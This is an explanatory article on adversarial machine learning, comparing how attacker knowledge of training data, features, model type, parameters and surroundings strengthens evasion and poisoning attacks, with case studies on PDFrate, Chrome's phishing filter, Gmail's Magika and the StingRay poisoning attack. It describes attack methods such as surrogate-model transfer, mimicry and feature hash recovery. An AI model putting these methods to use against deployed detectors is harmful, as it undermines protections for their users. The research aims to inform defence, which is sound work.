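# How insider knowledge of training data, environment and sensors strengthens attacks on AI systems

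## What an attacker can know about an AI system

Adversarial machine learning is the study of deliberate attacks on systems that learn from data, and of defences against them. These attacks target a trained model, which is a function whose internal numbers, called parameters, are set by training on many examples. Spam filters, malware detectors, face-recognition services and the vision software in cars all contain such models. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces the field back to 2004, when researchers showed that a few well-chosen changes to the wording of a spam email would get it past a simple filter and leave the message readable.

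Attackers vary widely in what they know about an AI system. The engineer who built an email filter knows how it works, but someone who can only send emails and see which ones arrive has to guess. The contractor who labelled the training emails, the firm that supplied the software, and perhaps a stranger who has obtained an internal document fall between these two. How much their knowledge helps them depends on which facts they have, the kind of attack, and how much of the input they can alter.

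### Evasion and poisoning

An evasion attack makes a trained model get an input wrong by changing the input, not the model. The taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from the US standards agency NIST (2025) gives two physical examples: printed eyeglass frames that misled a face-recognition system, and black and white stickers that misled a road-sign classifier.

A poisoning attack comes earlier, during training. The attacker plants or alters training data so that the trained model misbehaves. Some attacks aim to make the model too inaccurate for its legitimate users to rely on. Others have a narrower aim, such as creating a backdoor, where the model behaves normally unless an input contains a pattern the attacker chose in advance.

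An evasion attacker wants facts about a finished model, while a poisoner has to predict a model that doesn't exist yet, including how the poison will change it. Facts about how the operator collects data and trains on it are therefore more useful to the poisoner.

### Training data, features, algorithm, parameters

Biggio and Roli divide the attacker's knowledge into four components, $\theta = (D, X, f, w)$, and much later work follows their account. $D$ is the training data, meaning the examples and their labels. $X$ is the set of features, the measured properties of an input that the model uses. For an image these are usually the pixel values; for a PDF file they might be the counts of each keyword. $f$ is the learning algorithm, which covers the type of model (such as a linear classifier or a neural network with a given layout) and the quantity that training is meant to minimise. $w$ is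 the set of parameters, the numbers that training produces.

Some facts about an AI system are much easier to guess than others. An attacker can guess without inside knowledge that an image classifier takes pixels as input. The features a malware detector uses are less obvious, and Biggio and Roli give an example of how guessing them wrong can make an attack fail. Padding a program with instructions that never execute may well confuse a detector that only analyses code, but it has no effect on one that runs the program and monitors its behaviour.

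The components also overlap. An attacker with the data, the features and the algorithm can train something close to the original model, and an attacker with the parameters may not need the data at all. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) describes an attack on a neural network that recognised handwritten digits. The attack used the network's layout and parameters but no information about its training set, so a leaked copy of the model file would have been enough. It produced the intended error in 97.10% of attempts and changed about 4% of the input features on average.

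### White-box, grey-box and black-box

Researchers usually reduce all this to three labels. In a white-box attack the attacker knows the whole system, in a grey-box attack part of it, and in a black-box attack none of its internals. The definitions vary between papers. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) uses "black-box" for a set of knowledge that Biggio and Roli elsewhere classify as grey-box, though both co-wrote the paper.

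| Label and source | Training data | Features | Algorithm | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box, Biggio and Roli | known | known | known | known |
| Grey-box with surrogate data, Biggio and Roli | similar data | known | known | estimated |
| Grey-box with surrogate learner, Biggio and Roli | similar data | known | guessed | estimated |
| Black-box, Biggio and Roli | similar data | partly known | guessed | estimated |
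| Black-box, Demontis and colleagues | similar data | known | guessed | estimated |

Differences in query access further complicate the comparison. Biggio and Roli's black-box attacker can send inputs to the target and see its outputs, while the one in Demontis and colleagues' paper knows more about the features but can't query the target for feedback.

More recent definitions still differ. NIST counts as grey-box an attacker who knows the model's layout but not its parameters, and also one who knows the model and its parameters but not the training data. These are very different attackers, since Papernot and colleagues' evidence suggests that the second can do nearly everything a white-box attacker can, at least in evasion. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of attacks on computer vision, defines grey-box more narrowly, as an attacker who lacks the exact parameters but has either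 the layout or some similar training data. *Adversarial Attacks in Multimodal Systems* (2025), a survey for practitioners, has no grey-box category. *Membership Inference Attacks on Large-Scale Models* (2025), which surveys attacks that test whether a given record was in a training set, criticises some studies for claiming a black-box setting when theirs is grey-box. A success rate for a "black-box attack" is therefore hard to interpret without checking what the attacker knew at the start.

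An attacker always knows at least a little about the system. Biggio and Roli point out that even their zero-knowledge attacker knows what task the model performs, and can infer from this roughly what data trained it. If the model distinguishes animals, for example, the attacker can assume it was trained on pictures of those animals.

### What the four components leave out

The four-part account treats the model as an isolated function that takes a list of numbers and returns a label. An attacker can also know about the surroundings in which a working system operates.

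An attacker may also know the operating environment, which includes where the model runs and what happens to an input before and after the model processes it. NIST describes a commercial phishing-page detector that sends any page it is unsure about to human analysts. An attacker who doesn't know this may think that lowering the model's confidence is a success, when it actually sends the page to an analyst. Of 4,600 samples that this detector had marked as uncertain, researchers identified 100 as adversarial. The attackers had used cropping, masking and blurring, with no mathematical optimisation, so plenty of real evasion is cruder than the attacks in the research literature. The operating environment also includes the alarm threshold, which separates "malicious" from "harmless". An input that barely passes as harmless stops working if the operator tightens the threshold slightly.

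The other addition is the sensors, the cameras, microphones or gauges that turn the world into the model's input. A sticker on a road sign has to still work as an attack when the model sees it through a camera. NIST notes that physical attacks on object detectors must hold up under changes in distance, angle and lighting, and within the limits of the camera. Attackers commonly deal with this by designing one change that works across a range of simulated conditions. An attacker who knew the camera's position and usual lighting could presumably design for a much smaller range, which ought to be easier, though only an experiment can show how much easier.

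Knowledge of any sort is separate from leverage, the part of the input that the attacker can change. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017, first released in 2013) describes attacks on detectors of malicious PDF files. Inserting new objects into a PDF is easy, but removing old ones without corrupting the file is hard, so the attacker could only increase keyword counts. A perfectly informed attacker would have faced the same limit. The file also had to remain malicious for evading the detector to be useful. For this reason, Suciu and colleagues' FAIL model makes leverage a separate dimension, one of four.

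NIST observes that access to the training data, source code or parameters can be crucial to a strong attack even when the attacker cannot modify any of them.

### Who holds insider information

Two papers differ on how realistic it is for an attacker to know the whole system. *Divided We Fall* (2025), which proposes a defence against evasion, holds that real-world attackers can't get this white-box access, so it is mainly useful for research and testing. *Adversarial Attacks in Multimodal Systems* makes the more careful claim that typically only internal teams have such knowledge, and notes that open-source models are particularly exposed because their internals are public.

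Insider information seems best defined by its content, as non-public facts about an AI system, because these facts can spread beyond the internal team. Staff change jobs, hire contractors and share files with suppliers. The holder may therefore be an employee, someone working for a contractor or supplier, or an outsider who obtained leaked facts. Under this definition, an employee who knows only what is in the sales brochure has no insider information. An outsider with a leaked configuration file does have it, and knows as much about the file's contents as the engineer who wrote it.

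Under this definition, the published parameters of an open model are not insider information, but the threshold and filters that a company has put around the model may well be. The definition also excludes authority. An engineer with permission to edit the training set can influence the model in ways that someone with a leaked document cannot. If a comparison between "insiders" and "outsiders" ignores this difference, it will attribute effects of access to knowledge.

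Facts that the model itself reveals are a borderline case. *SoK* (Duddu, He and colleagues, 2026), a systematisation of how attackers can help one another, describes attacks that recover training records, estimate the make-up of the training set or build a working copy of the model by querying it. Attackers can pass the results to one another. An attacker who queries a model until some altered input gets through usually discards the other answers, but these are valuable to anyone who wants to copy the model, so the first attacker could sell them or the two could split the cost of the queries.

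### Surrogate models and transfer

An attacker who lacks the target's parameters can often build the attack on a stand-in, called a surrogate model. If the attack also works on the target, it is said to transfer.

1. The attacker gathers data that resembles the target's training data, for instance legitimate and spam emails from another source.
2. The attacker labels the data, either with the true answers or, where queries are possible, with the answers the target gives.
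3. The attacker trains a surrogate on these examples, using the target's features and type of model if known and guesses if not.
4. Since the surrogate's parameters are the attacker's own, the attacker can calculate which changes to an input would push the surrogate into error. This is a white-box attack on the stand-in.
5. The attacker sends the altered input to the real target and hopes that it errs in the same way.

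Insider information can improve the second and third steps, and above all the first.

Biggio and colleagues ran an early version of this on their PDF detectors. They trained each target on 500 files and gave the attacker 100 others, labelled by the target, to train a surrogate. The attacker knew the features and the type of classifier, but not the training data or parameters. They measured how many malicious files got through when the detector was set to raise false alarms on 0.5% of harmless ones. When the attacker had full knowledge, 5 to 10 additions to a file were almost always enough to get past a linear detector. When the attacker used the surrogate, the detectors they tested failed only slightly less often, so the 100 files made up for most of what the attacker was missing. But the attacker had the right features in every run, so the experiment doesn't show what would have happened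 without them.

Neural networks were harder to attack, even for an attacker with full knowledge. Their output was so flat far from the decision boundary that the attack often had no slope to follow. Biggio and colleagues worked around this by also making each malicious file look more like known legitimate ones. This requires samples of what the system classifies as normal, which insiders also tend to have.

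### Gradient alignment

Demontis and colleagues use the loss and its gradient to explain why an attack on one model can work on another. The loss is a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse, and its gradient gives the direction in which a small change to the input raises the loss fastest.

A white-box attacker who may change the input by a distance $\varepsilon$ moves it along the target's own gradient, $\nabla\ell$. The loss then rises by about $\varepsilon\|\nabla\ell\|$, the size of the step times the length of the gradient. An attacker with a surrogate moves the same distance along the surrogate's gradient, $\nabla\hat\ell$, and the target's loss rises by

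$$\Delta\ell \approx \varepsilon\,\|\nabla\ell\|\,R, \qquad R = \frac{\nabla\hat\ell\cdot\nabla\ell}{\|\nabla\hat\ell\|\,\|\nabla\ell\|}.$$

$R$ is the cosine of the angle between the surrogate's gradient and the target's. It equals 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, and it gives the fraction of the white-box effect that transfers to the target.

A linear classifier is a simple example because its score is a weighted sum of the features, so its gradient is the same everywhere. Suppose the weight vector has length 2 and an input's score is 1.0 from the decision boundary, on the correct side. An attacker who knows the weights moves the input 0.6 along the weight vector, toward the boundary. The score changes by 2 × 0.6 = 1.2, which is more than 1.0, so the attack succeeds.

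If the attacker instead has a surrogate whose cosine alignment with the target is 0.5, the same change of 0.6 moves the score by 2 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.6, and the attack fails. To succeed, the attacker needs a change larger than 1.0, twice the 0.5 that the informed attacker had to exceed.

Whether knowing the weights matters depends on the attacker's leverage. If the attacker can change the input by 1.2, both attacks succeed and knowing the weights gives no advantage. If the limit is 0.6, only the attack that uses the weights succeeds, although a surrogate with an alignment of about 0.84 would also be enough. If the limit is 0.4, both fail. Leverage can also restrict the direction of the change. Suppose the classifier has two features with equal weights and the attacker can alter only one of them. Changing that feature by 0.6 moves the score by only about 0.85, so the attack fails even with perfect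 knowledge.

The formula assumes the loss changes at a constant rate over the whole step, which is exact for a linear score but only approximate for a neural network. Demontis and colleagues therefore tested it, first on models that tell a handwritten 8 from a 9. They trained targets on 5,900 images and surrogates on 5,900 different ones, allowed no queries, and repeated the experiment ten times. The better aligned a surrogate was with the target, the closer its attack came to the white-box result. Surrogates trained on only a fifth of the data produced attacks that transferred about as well. Simpler surrogates did better on average than complex ones, because they learn smoother functions that depend less on the particular training examples. The main findings also held for Android malware.

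For poisoning, by contrast, the best surrogates were generally those with about the same level of regularisation as the target (regularisation is a penalty during training that keeps a model simple). Demontis and colleagues therefore advise a poisoner to find out the target's level, which is a single training setting that sits in a configuration file and that nobody would think of as a secret. More knowledge usually helps an attacker, but the white-box attack is not always the strongest in practice. In some poisoning runs, an attack designed on a surrogate did more damage than one designed on the target itself, because the smoother surrogate led the search to a better solution.

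Duddu and colleagues list four factors from earlier work that make evasion attacks transfer better: data that overlaps with the training set, data from a similar distribution, a surrogate that behaves like the target, and a surrogate with a similar architecture. Their framework records only the direction of each effect, but a company deciding what to keep secret also needs to know the size, so it can tell which missing fact would hinder an attacker most. The PDF experiment suggests that training data and parameters can be easy to replace for an attacker who already has the features, but that may not be true of a car, a water plant or a language model with access to someone's email.

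## A PDF malware detector whose design was published

PDFrate was an online service that estimated how likely a PDF file was to be malicious. Its developers, at George Mason University, had described how it worked in a research paper and a technical report, so an outsider could look up most of what a commercial vendor would keep secret. In 2014 Šrndić and Laskov, in *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier*, used the service to measure how much knowing these details helped an attacker. They used only public information, not insider information, but they withheld parts of it from some of their simulated attackers, which gives an idea of how much a leak of each part would have helped an attacker.

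PDFrate was a random forest of 1,000 decision trees that each voted on whether a file was malicious, and it showed users the share that voted "malicious". The trees used 202 features, such as the file's size, the number of fonts and the length of the author's name, and the developers had documented 135 of them. The developers had also listed the 10,000 training files for one of the service's three models. These files, half of them malicious, came from a downloadable collection called Contagio. Šrndić and Laskov attacked this model because they couldn't obtain the training data of the other two.

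Despite knowing a lot about PDFrate, the attackers could change only 68 of its features, and could only increase 33 of those. They did this by adding text to a part of the file that PDF readers skip. PDFrate counted the added text because it searched the raw bytes for keywords without interpreting the file's structure, while the file still opened normally and remained malicious. Because the features depended on one another, the attackers rarely got exactly the values they were aiming for. For example, adding text made the file longer, which shifted the relative position of everything in it.

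### The F, FT, FC and FTC scenarios

Šrndić and Laskov named each scenario after what the attacker knows well: F for the features, T for the training data and C for the classifier, meaning the type of model and its settings. Of the eight possible combinations, they tested the four that include F. An attacker without C used a support vector machine, a different type of classifier from PDFrate's. An attacker without T collected a substitute training set of the same size from a virus-scanning service and web searches. No attacker got feedback from PDFrate while preparing an attack.

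Šrndić and Laskov used two strategies, a mimicry attack and a gradient attack. A mimicry attack changes a malicious file's features to match those of a benign file as closely as possible. They tried 30 benign files as patterns for each malicious one, scored the results on their own stand-in for PDFrate, and submitted only the best. The gradient attack, which Biggio and colleagues had already used on PDF detectors, works on a surrogate model. A random forest has no gradient to follow, so this attack was possible only in scenarios F and FT, where the surrogate was a support vector machine.

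Each attack started from the same 100 malicious files, taken from PDFrate's training set, which made evasion harder. All but three scored 100% before the attacks. An attacker who knew only the features reduced the median score to about 33% with the gradient attack. An attacker who also knew the training data and classifier type reduced it to about 28% with mimicry.

In *When a Tree Falls* (2017, first presented in 2016), PDFrate's developers, Smutz and Stavrou, later reran the attacks with the same data and counted how many files fell below two possible cut-offs.

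| Scenario | Attack | Median score, Šrndić and Laskov | Files under 50%, Smutz and Stavrou | Files at 25% or less, Smutz and Stavrou |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | mimicry | 42% | 72 of 100 | 2 of 100 |
| F | gradient | 34% | 99 of 100 | 7 of 100 |
| FC | mimicry | 37% | 85 of 100 | 7 of 100 |
| FT | mimicry | not stated | 74 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| FT | gradient | 29% | 99 of 100 | 4 of 100 |
| FTC | mimicry | 28% | 95 of 100 | 33 of 100 |

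How much the extra knowledge helps depends heavily on the threshold the operator sets for flagging files. If PDFrate flags files at 50% or more, an attacker who knows only the features gets 99 of 100 files through, so knowing the training data can add almost nothing. If it flags everything above 25%, the best attack with feature knowledge alone succeeds 7 times and the fully informed one 33 times. However, on about 99,700 benign documents from a real network, the stricter setting would have raised the number of false alarms from 243 to 1,651.

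At the stricter cut-off, the classifier type and the training data were worth much more together than separately. Mimicry went from 2 successes to 7 with the first and to 10 with the second, but to 33 with both. (With 100 files per scenario, the difference between 7 and 10 could easily be chance. The jump to 33 probably isn't.)

One likely reason is that having both the training data and the right type of model let the attacker test files accurately on a local copy first. An attacker choosing the best of 30 candidates needs a copy that ranks them correctly. In scenario FC, with the right type of model but substitute data, the local copy gave the finished files a median score of about 18%, while PDFrate gave them 37%. In scenario FTC, with both, the local copy gave 29% and PDFrate gave 28%.

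Smutz and Stavrou also submitted the FTC files to another of PDFrate's models, whose training set of over 100,000 documents was unpublished. Only 7 of the 100 files scored 25% or less, compared with 33 on the model they were designed for.

### Whether the features matter most

Šrndić and Laskov concluded that knowledge of the features contributed most to the attacks' success, followed by knowledge of the training data. Only the second part of this ranking rests on a comparison, because every attacker they tested knew the features. They left the four scenarios without feature knowledge to future work because they knew of no technique for them. They also showed that knowing two thirds of the feature list can be enough, a useful but separate result.

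Besides having the list of features, the attacker in Scenario F could alter a third of them and knew that PDFrate read raw bytes that PDF readers ignore.

Xu, Qi and Evans (2016), in *Automatically Evading Classifiers*, later tested an attack on PDF detectors that did not use the feature list. Their attacker knew only roughly that the detector looked at file structure, but could submit files and see their scores. Their program made random changes to a malicious file, ran the results in an isolated test computer to check that they were still malicious, and kept the most promising versions. It found evasive versions of all 500 files it started from, both for a re-implementation of PDFrate and for Hidost, a detector designed to resist evasion. This took about six days for PDFrate and two for Hidost on one desktop computer. Score feedback can therefore replace the feature list, at least for an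 attacker who can submit files freely. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that hiding the scores might make their method infeasible.

They also tested each set of evasive files on the other detector, which is closer to the situation of an attacker who has guessed the wrong features and can't query the target. Files made to evade Hidost also evaded the PDFrate copy for 388 of the 500 originals, but files made to evade the PDFrate copy also evaded Hidost for only 2. Changes to the structure that Hidost uses also disturb the counts that PDFrate uses, but the reverse is rarely true. An attacker who guesses the wrong features can thus lose about a fifth of the successes or nearly all of them.

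An attack can also succeed without using the features. In reverse mimicry, the attacker hides malicious content in a benign PDF and changes the file as little as possible. *Digital Investigation of PDF Files* (2017), a survey, classes this as an attack that uses no specific knowledge of the target. Smutz and Stavrou tested 300 such files on the Contagio model, and 200 scored 25% or less, twice the success rate of the fully informed mimicry attack. On the model with the unpublished training set, only 81 did. All 81 concealed a complete malicious PDF in a compressed section that the public website didn't unpack, though systems that use PDFrate in practice usually do. The success of that attack therefore depends on whether the system around the model unpacks such sections, which the letters F, T and C don't cover.

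Recent studies of malware detectors more broadly still don't isolate the effect of knowing a detector's features. In *REPLICANT* (2026), the white-box attacker has the target's scores and its feature representation, while the black-box attacker sees only verdicts and works from a surrogate trained on distinctly different data, so any gap between their results reflects several things the black-box attacker lacks. In *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026), the black-box attacker knows the type of features and can query for a score, but has to alter a working program, while the white-box attacker changes feature values directly. The two therefore differ in what they can change as well as in what they know.

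### Vaccination and hidden features

PDFrate's developers assumed that an attacker would disguise the few most informative features by giving them values typical of benign files, so they proposed disguising some of the malicious training files in the same way. Šrndić and Laskov call this "vaccination". In their tests it worked well against the expected attack but had no effect on their own mimicry attack, which reduced detection accuracy to below 10%. The detector became resistant again when malicious training files were disguised using the mimicry attack.

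The defence failed against a realistic attack, and the attack it did protect against was hardly a threat. The developers had simulated that attack by editing the feature values directly, which gave the attacker unrealistic control. When Šrndić and Laskov tried to produce real PDF files with those values, they could control only five of the ten most important features, and the attack was ineffective.

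Šrndić and Laskov argue that the only real protection for a detector built on hand-picked, easily computed features is to hide most of what matters about those features. PDFrate's designers left 67 of its 202 features undocumented, but a copy built without those 67 still predicted its scores closely, so hiding a third of the features doesn't seem to be enough. Šrndić and Laskov also suggest alternatives that don't depend on secrecy, such as using features more closely tied to the malicious behaviour itself, or spreading the model's reliance over many more features.

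### Google's phishing filter

Google went further and disguised every feature that Chrome's phishing filter used. But the filter ran on the user's computer, so any attacker could get a copy. Liang, Su and colleagues reverse-engineered it in *Cracking Classifiers for Evasion*, presented in 2016, when Chrome had over a billion users.

The filter computed its score from 2,130 rules, each with a weight $W_i$ and nearly all with between one and four features. These features described the page's address, its layout or its text, and each had a value $V_{ij}$ between 0 and 1:

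$$L = \sum_i W_i \prod_j V_{ij}, \qquad \text{score} = \frac{e^L}{1+e^L}.$$

If the score was below 0.5, which means $L$ was negative, Chrome treated the page as legitimate. Otherwise it asked Google's servers to check the page's address. A page that got past the local filter therefore also avoided the server check.

Liang and colleagues could read the weights from the browser's memory. The features were harder to recover because Google had stored them as hashes, codes that are easy to compute from a word but practically impossible to reverse. However, an attacker can compute the hashes of likely words and look for matches. This was feasible because most of the features were words, short phrases and parts of web addresses, which limited the number of plausible candidates. Using ordinary text collections, lists of addresses and some blind guessing, Liang and colleagues recovered 815 of the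 1,009 features within hours. This exposed 1,807 of the rules completely and another 196 in part.

They then altered 100 recent phishing pages, either by adding features that lowered the score or by removing ones that raised it. Each method got all 100 past the filter. In one case, an imitation of a bank's login page, six added terms reduced the score from 0.9986 to 0.2784. In the formula, $L$ falls from about 6.6 to about −1.0, an average drop of roughly 1.25 per added term.

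The experiment didn't include an attacker who lacked the recovered features, so the 100% success rate doesn't show how much those features contributed. An attacker with a copy of the filter can also test pages privately as often as needed and see the score, and Xu and colleagues' results suggest that this might have been enough. Liang and colleagues considered longer phrases, closed source code and deliberately obscure code as remedies. They thought each would slow attackers down but not stop them, and called protecting classifiers on users' machines an open problem.

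### Gmail's file-type detector

Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, tested attacks on a system in current use, varying how much the attacker knew about it. Gmail uses a neural network called Magika to help identify each attachment's file type and send it to the right specialised scanner. Malware that Magika mistakes for another type may go to a scanner that isn't designed to catch it. Google had released Magika as open-source software with the same parameters Gmail used, so anyone could mount a white-box attack without a leak.

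The researchers, most of them at Google or Google DeepMind, used 1,130 files of 113 types to measure how often they could make Magika misidentify a file. They tested the whole Gmail system only as a proof of concept. With Google's permission, they sent a malicious PDF to their own account, and it arrived, but they had to remove its file extension first.

With the exact parameters, an attacker could fool Magika in 90% of cases by changing 10 bytes of a file. With a single retrained copy, which differed only in the randomness of training, the attacker succeeded in 35% of cases. Nasr and colleagues call this second attacker black-box, but Biggio and Roli would call it grey-box because it has the architecture, the training code and similar data. The 55-percentage-point gap is a fairly clean measure of how much the parameters alone help an attacker. Keeping the parameters secret gives the defender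 only a temporary advantage, because an attacker can train more copies and look for changes that fool all of them at once. With enough copies, the success rate approached that of the white-box attack.

The researchers next tried hiding part of the feature extraction. Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of each file, taken from the beginning, middle and end, and they moved these positions and kept the new ones secret. This made a single copy much less useful, but an attacker who trained up to 4,096 copies with guessed positions got above 90% again. An attacker who first sent test files to narrow down the positions needed less computing. Guessing worked because there were too few sensible positions to choose from, as with the likely words in the phishing filter.

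The researchers' final defence scrambles the input with one round of AES, a standard encryption method, using a secret key that is much harder to guess. The model learns to classify the scrambled bytes. An attacker who trained 512 models with other keys and changed 50 bytes succeeded only 20% of the time. The scrambling adds less than a microsecond per file and reduces accuracy only slightly. Google has deployed the defence in Gmail.

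Anyone who obtained the key and the parameters could still mount a white-box attack. The protection also weakens as the attacker changes more of the file, since enough changes cause errors even if they are random. Nasr and colleagues found that most common file formats let an attacker alter more than 1,000 bytes without breaking the file, far more than the 50 in their test.

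## Image and Android malware classifiers attacked with partial knowledge

Every attacker in the PDFrate experiments knew the features, so those experiments didn't test how an attacker would do without them. In *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018) tested an evasion attack and a poisoning attack by attackers who could see only some of the features. For both attacks, they also took away, one at a time, the attacker's knowledge of the algorithm, the training data and the ability to change parts of the input.

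### The FAIL model

FAIL stands for features, algorithm, instances and leverage. Suppose an operator trains a model with algorithm $A$ on a training set $S^*$. The FAIL model describes an attacker by four things:

- $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of features the attacker can read. A vendor might hide some of them, such as measurements from a proprietary analysis tool.
- $A'$ is the learning algorithm the attacker uses for the surrogate model. It may be the wrong type, or the right type with the wrong settings.
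- $S'$ is the set of labelled examples the attacker has, which may be all of $S^*$, part of it, or a substitute from elsewhere.
- $\mathcal{W}$ is the set of features the attacker can change, in other words the attacker's leverage.

Real systems often mix public and secret parts. Suciu and colleagues give the example of a commercial malware detector with a publicly known architecture, private training data from customers' machines, and both known and undisclosed features. When they sorted earlier attacks by the four dimensions, they found several whose designers had implicitly assumed that the attacker could change every pixel.

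### Evading a digit classifier

For the evasion experiment, Suciu and colleagues trained a small neural network that recognised handwritten digits with 98.95% accuracy. They attacked it with a method Papernot and colleagues published in 2015, which alters selected pixels until the network classifies the image as a digit the attacker chose. They ran 100 attacks in each of 11 settings and recorded how often the altered images fooled the attacker's own model and how often they fooled the victim's.

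| Attacker's limitation | Success on attacker's model | Success on victim |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 80% |
| Features: 32% of pixels unknown | 67% | 3% |
| Features: 62% of pixels unknown | 86% | 7% |
| Algorithm: one hidden layer too few | 99% | 10% |
| Algorithm: half the neurons in the fully connected layers | 82% | 20% |
| Instances: 70% of the training set | 93% | 18% |
| Instances: 80% of the training set plus similar images, 45,000 in all | 90% | 18% |
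| Instances: 80% of the training set plus similar images, 50,000 in all | 96% | 19% |
| Leverage: can change 18% of the image | 80% | 4% |
| Leverage: can change 41% of the image | 80% | 34% |
| Leverage: can change 62% of the image | 80% | 80% |

An attacker who can't query the victim can measure success only on their own model, and that rate is a poor predictor of success against the victim. The attacker whose surrogate lacked a layer would have expected 99% of attacks to succeed, but only 10% did. Most of the less informed attackers would have expected more success than the fully informed one, because their surrogates were easier to fool.

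The unknown pixels formed a border around the image. The attacker trained a surrogate model on cropped images and altered those, and the researchers then put the border back before testing the images on the victim model. They compare this to attacking a self-driving car without knowing whether its camera has a wide or narrow angle, though the experiment involved no camera.

The attacker probably failed because a surrogate trained on cropped images learned a function too different from the victim's. The leverage results suggest that lack of access to the border wasn't the cause. When the researchers discarded the fully informed attacker's changes to the outer 38% of the image, success stayed at 80% and the average size of the changes was the same, so the attack had hardly used those pixels. Yet an attacker missing a border of roughly that size succeeded only 3% of the time, despite making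 changes almost three times as large.

Suciu and colleagues take the 18–19% success rates as evidence that evasion is much harder when the attacker has fewer of the victim's training examples. But an attacker with the full training set and a slightly wrong network did hardly better, at 20%. The fully informed attacker had identical success rates on both models, presumably because they were the same model. The drop from 80% to about 19% may therefore come mostly from not having the victim's parameters.

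Separating the two would have required an attacker who had the whole training set and the right architecture but had to train a new copy of the model. Nasr and colleagues tested such an attacker against Gmail's file-type detector, and retraining alone cut the attacker's successes by more than half.

In the leverage settings, the attacker also did not know which pixels were protected. The attacker designed each attack for the whole image and so expected 80% success, but the researchers then discarded the changes to protected pixels. An attacker who knew which pixels were protected could have concentrated on the others and might have done better than 4% or 34%.

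### Poisoning with StingRay

Suciu and colleagues' poisoning attack, StingRay, aims to make the trained model misclassify one particular input while working normally on almost everything else. The attacker can add examples to the training data but can't choose their labels. This is realistic for malware detection, where anyone may submit an app but the vendor decides whether to label it malicious. The attack has four steps:

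1. The attacker chooses a target, such as a malicious app, and finds harmless apps that resemble it.
2. The attacker gives each harmless app a few of the target's features, but not so many that it would be labelled malicious.
3. The attacker adds these apps to their own training data and retrains the surrogate, making more until the surrogate classifies the target as harmless or the number reaches a limit.
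4. If the surrogate still performs well on other apps, the attacker releases the altered apps and hopes that the operator trains on them.

The researchers checked that the second step was feasible by building real Android apps and submitting them to the virus-scanning service VirusTotal. The service still considered the original versions of 11,847 apps harmless, and 89% of these apps kept that label after the changes.

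The researchers tested StingRay on Drebin, an Android malware detector, and on a neural network that classified small photographs. Drebin is a linear classifier with 545,333 features, such as the permissions an app requests. The attacker could add up to 425 apps, or 0.5% of the training set, and the researchers ran 1,717 attacks in each setting. For photographs, they used 100 targets and up to 64 poisoned images. In the table, "Expected" is the success rate on the surrogate, and "Achieved" is the share of all attempts that worked on both the surrogate and the victim.

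| Attacker's limitation | Malware, expected | Malware, achieved | Photographs, expected | Photographs, achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 78% | 70% |
| Most features unknown (80% for malware, 66% for photographs) | 79% | 3% | 84% | 71% |
| Fewer features unknown (40% and 39%) | 77% | 12% | 87% | 63% |
| Wrong algorithm or settings | 38–42% | 33–35% | 75–83% | 65–67% |
| Part of the training set (10% and 70%) | 69% | 27% | 73% | 68% |
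| Substitute data (all for malware, some for photographs) | 36–53% | 21–29% | 70–82% | 62–69% |
| Limited leverage, full training data | 32% | 32% | 80–83% | 70–78% |

Hiding features was by far the most effective defence for the malware detector. An attacker who knew a fifth of the features would have launched 79 of every 100 attacks, but only 3 would have succeeded. Hiding the algorithm or its settings helped much less. This supports Šrndić and Laskov's view that features matter most.

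For photographs, none of the limits on the attacker made much difference. Success rates ranged from 62% to 78%, but with 100 targets per setting, most of that variation could be chance. Even the fully informed attacker succeeded less often than expected, because of randomness in the training software.

The contrast may be partly due to how the researchers poisoned each model. They retrained Drebin from scratch on a data set with at most 0.5% poison. They poisoned the photograph classifier after its normal training, updating it with batches of 32 images that contained 4, 16 or 32 poisoned ones, whichever worked best. An attacker with this much control over the final updates may not need to know much else, so the result doesn't show that hiding features is useless for image classifiers in general.

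Two other applications show that limited leverage can hinder even a fully informed attacker. The first model predicts which software vulnerabilities criminals will exploit, partly from posts on Twitter. The attacker could post tweets but couldn't alter the vulnerability databases that supplied the other features, and succeeded in only 6% of attempts. The second model predicts which organisations will suffer a data breach. StingRay succeeded against it 63% of the time when the attacker had more leverage over the model's features and 5% when the attacker had less.

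In the Drebin experiment, an attacker with 8,514 of the victim's own training apps succeeded 27% of the time, while one with 8,514 different apps from the same distribution succeeded 21% of the time. With 43,865 substitute apps, success rose to 29%, so about five times as much data made up for having none of the originals. An attacker with the full training set still did far better, succeeding 50% of the time.

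This may not carry over to evasion. StingRay makes its poison by altering apps from the attacker's collection, and Suciu and colleagues think the poison works better when the original apps are also in the victim's training set. If so, knowing the exact training data would help a poisoner in a way that has no equivalent in evasion.

### Varying only the overlap in data

In *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap* (2021), Richards, Nguyen and colleagues come closer to isolating how much exact training data helps an attacker evade a model. They argue that earlier transfer experiments were unrealistic because the attacker had the training data but not the model, whereas companies often discuss their models and rarely share their labelled data. In one of their examples, a hospital uses a model to detect pain from patients' faces. Someone seeking drugs couldn't query the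 model but could collect similar pictures, probably without knowing exactly which categories of pain the hospital used.

They trained a surrogate and a victim with the same architecture, each on half of an image collection. They varied the proportion of training images the two models shared from 0% to 100%, keeping the size of each training set constant. They also varied how many classes (such as "dog" or "truck") the models shared. The attacker couldn't query the victim, and they measured success by the drop in the victim's accuracy on the shared classes. Because they trained the two models separately even at 100% overlap, the attacker never had the victim's parameters. The digit experiment didn't include this comparison.

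| Image collection | Correlation of success with shared data | Correlation of success with shared classes |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.32 | 0.82 |
| CIFAR-10 | −0.43 | 0.66 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.81 | −0.31 |
| Mini-ImageNet | 0.82 | 0.22 |

A correlation of 1 would mean that success rose in a straight line with overlap, and a negative correlation means that success tended to fall as overlap rose. For data alone, three of the four correlations are positive, with CIFAR-10 the exception, and both collections with 100 classes have correlations above 0.8. These results are less strange than Richards and colleagues suggest when they emphasise how unpredictable transfer is for an attacker. They say that the cause of the unexpected patterns is unknown.

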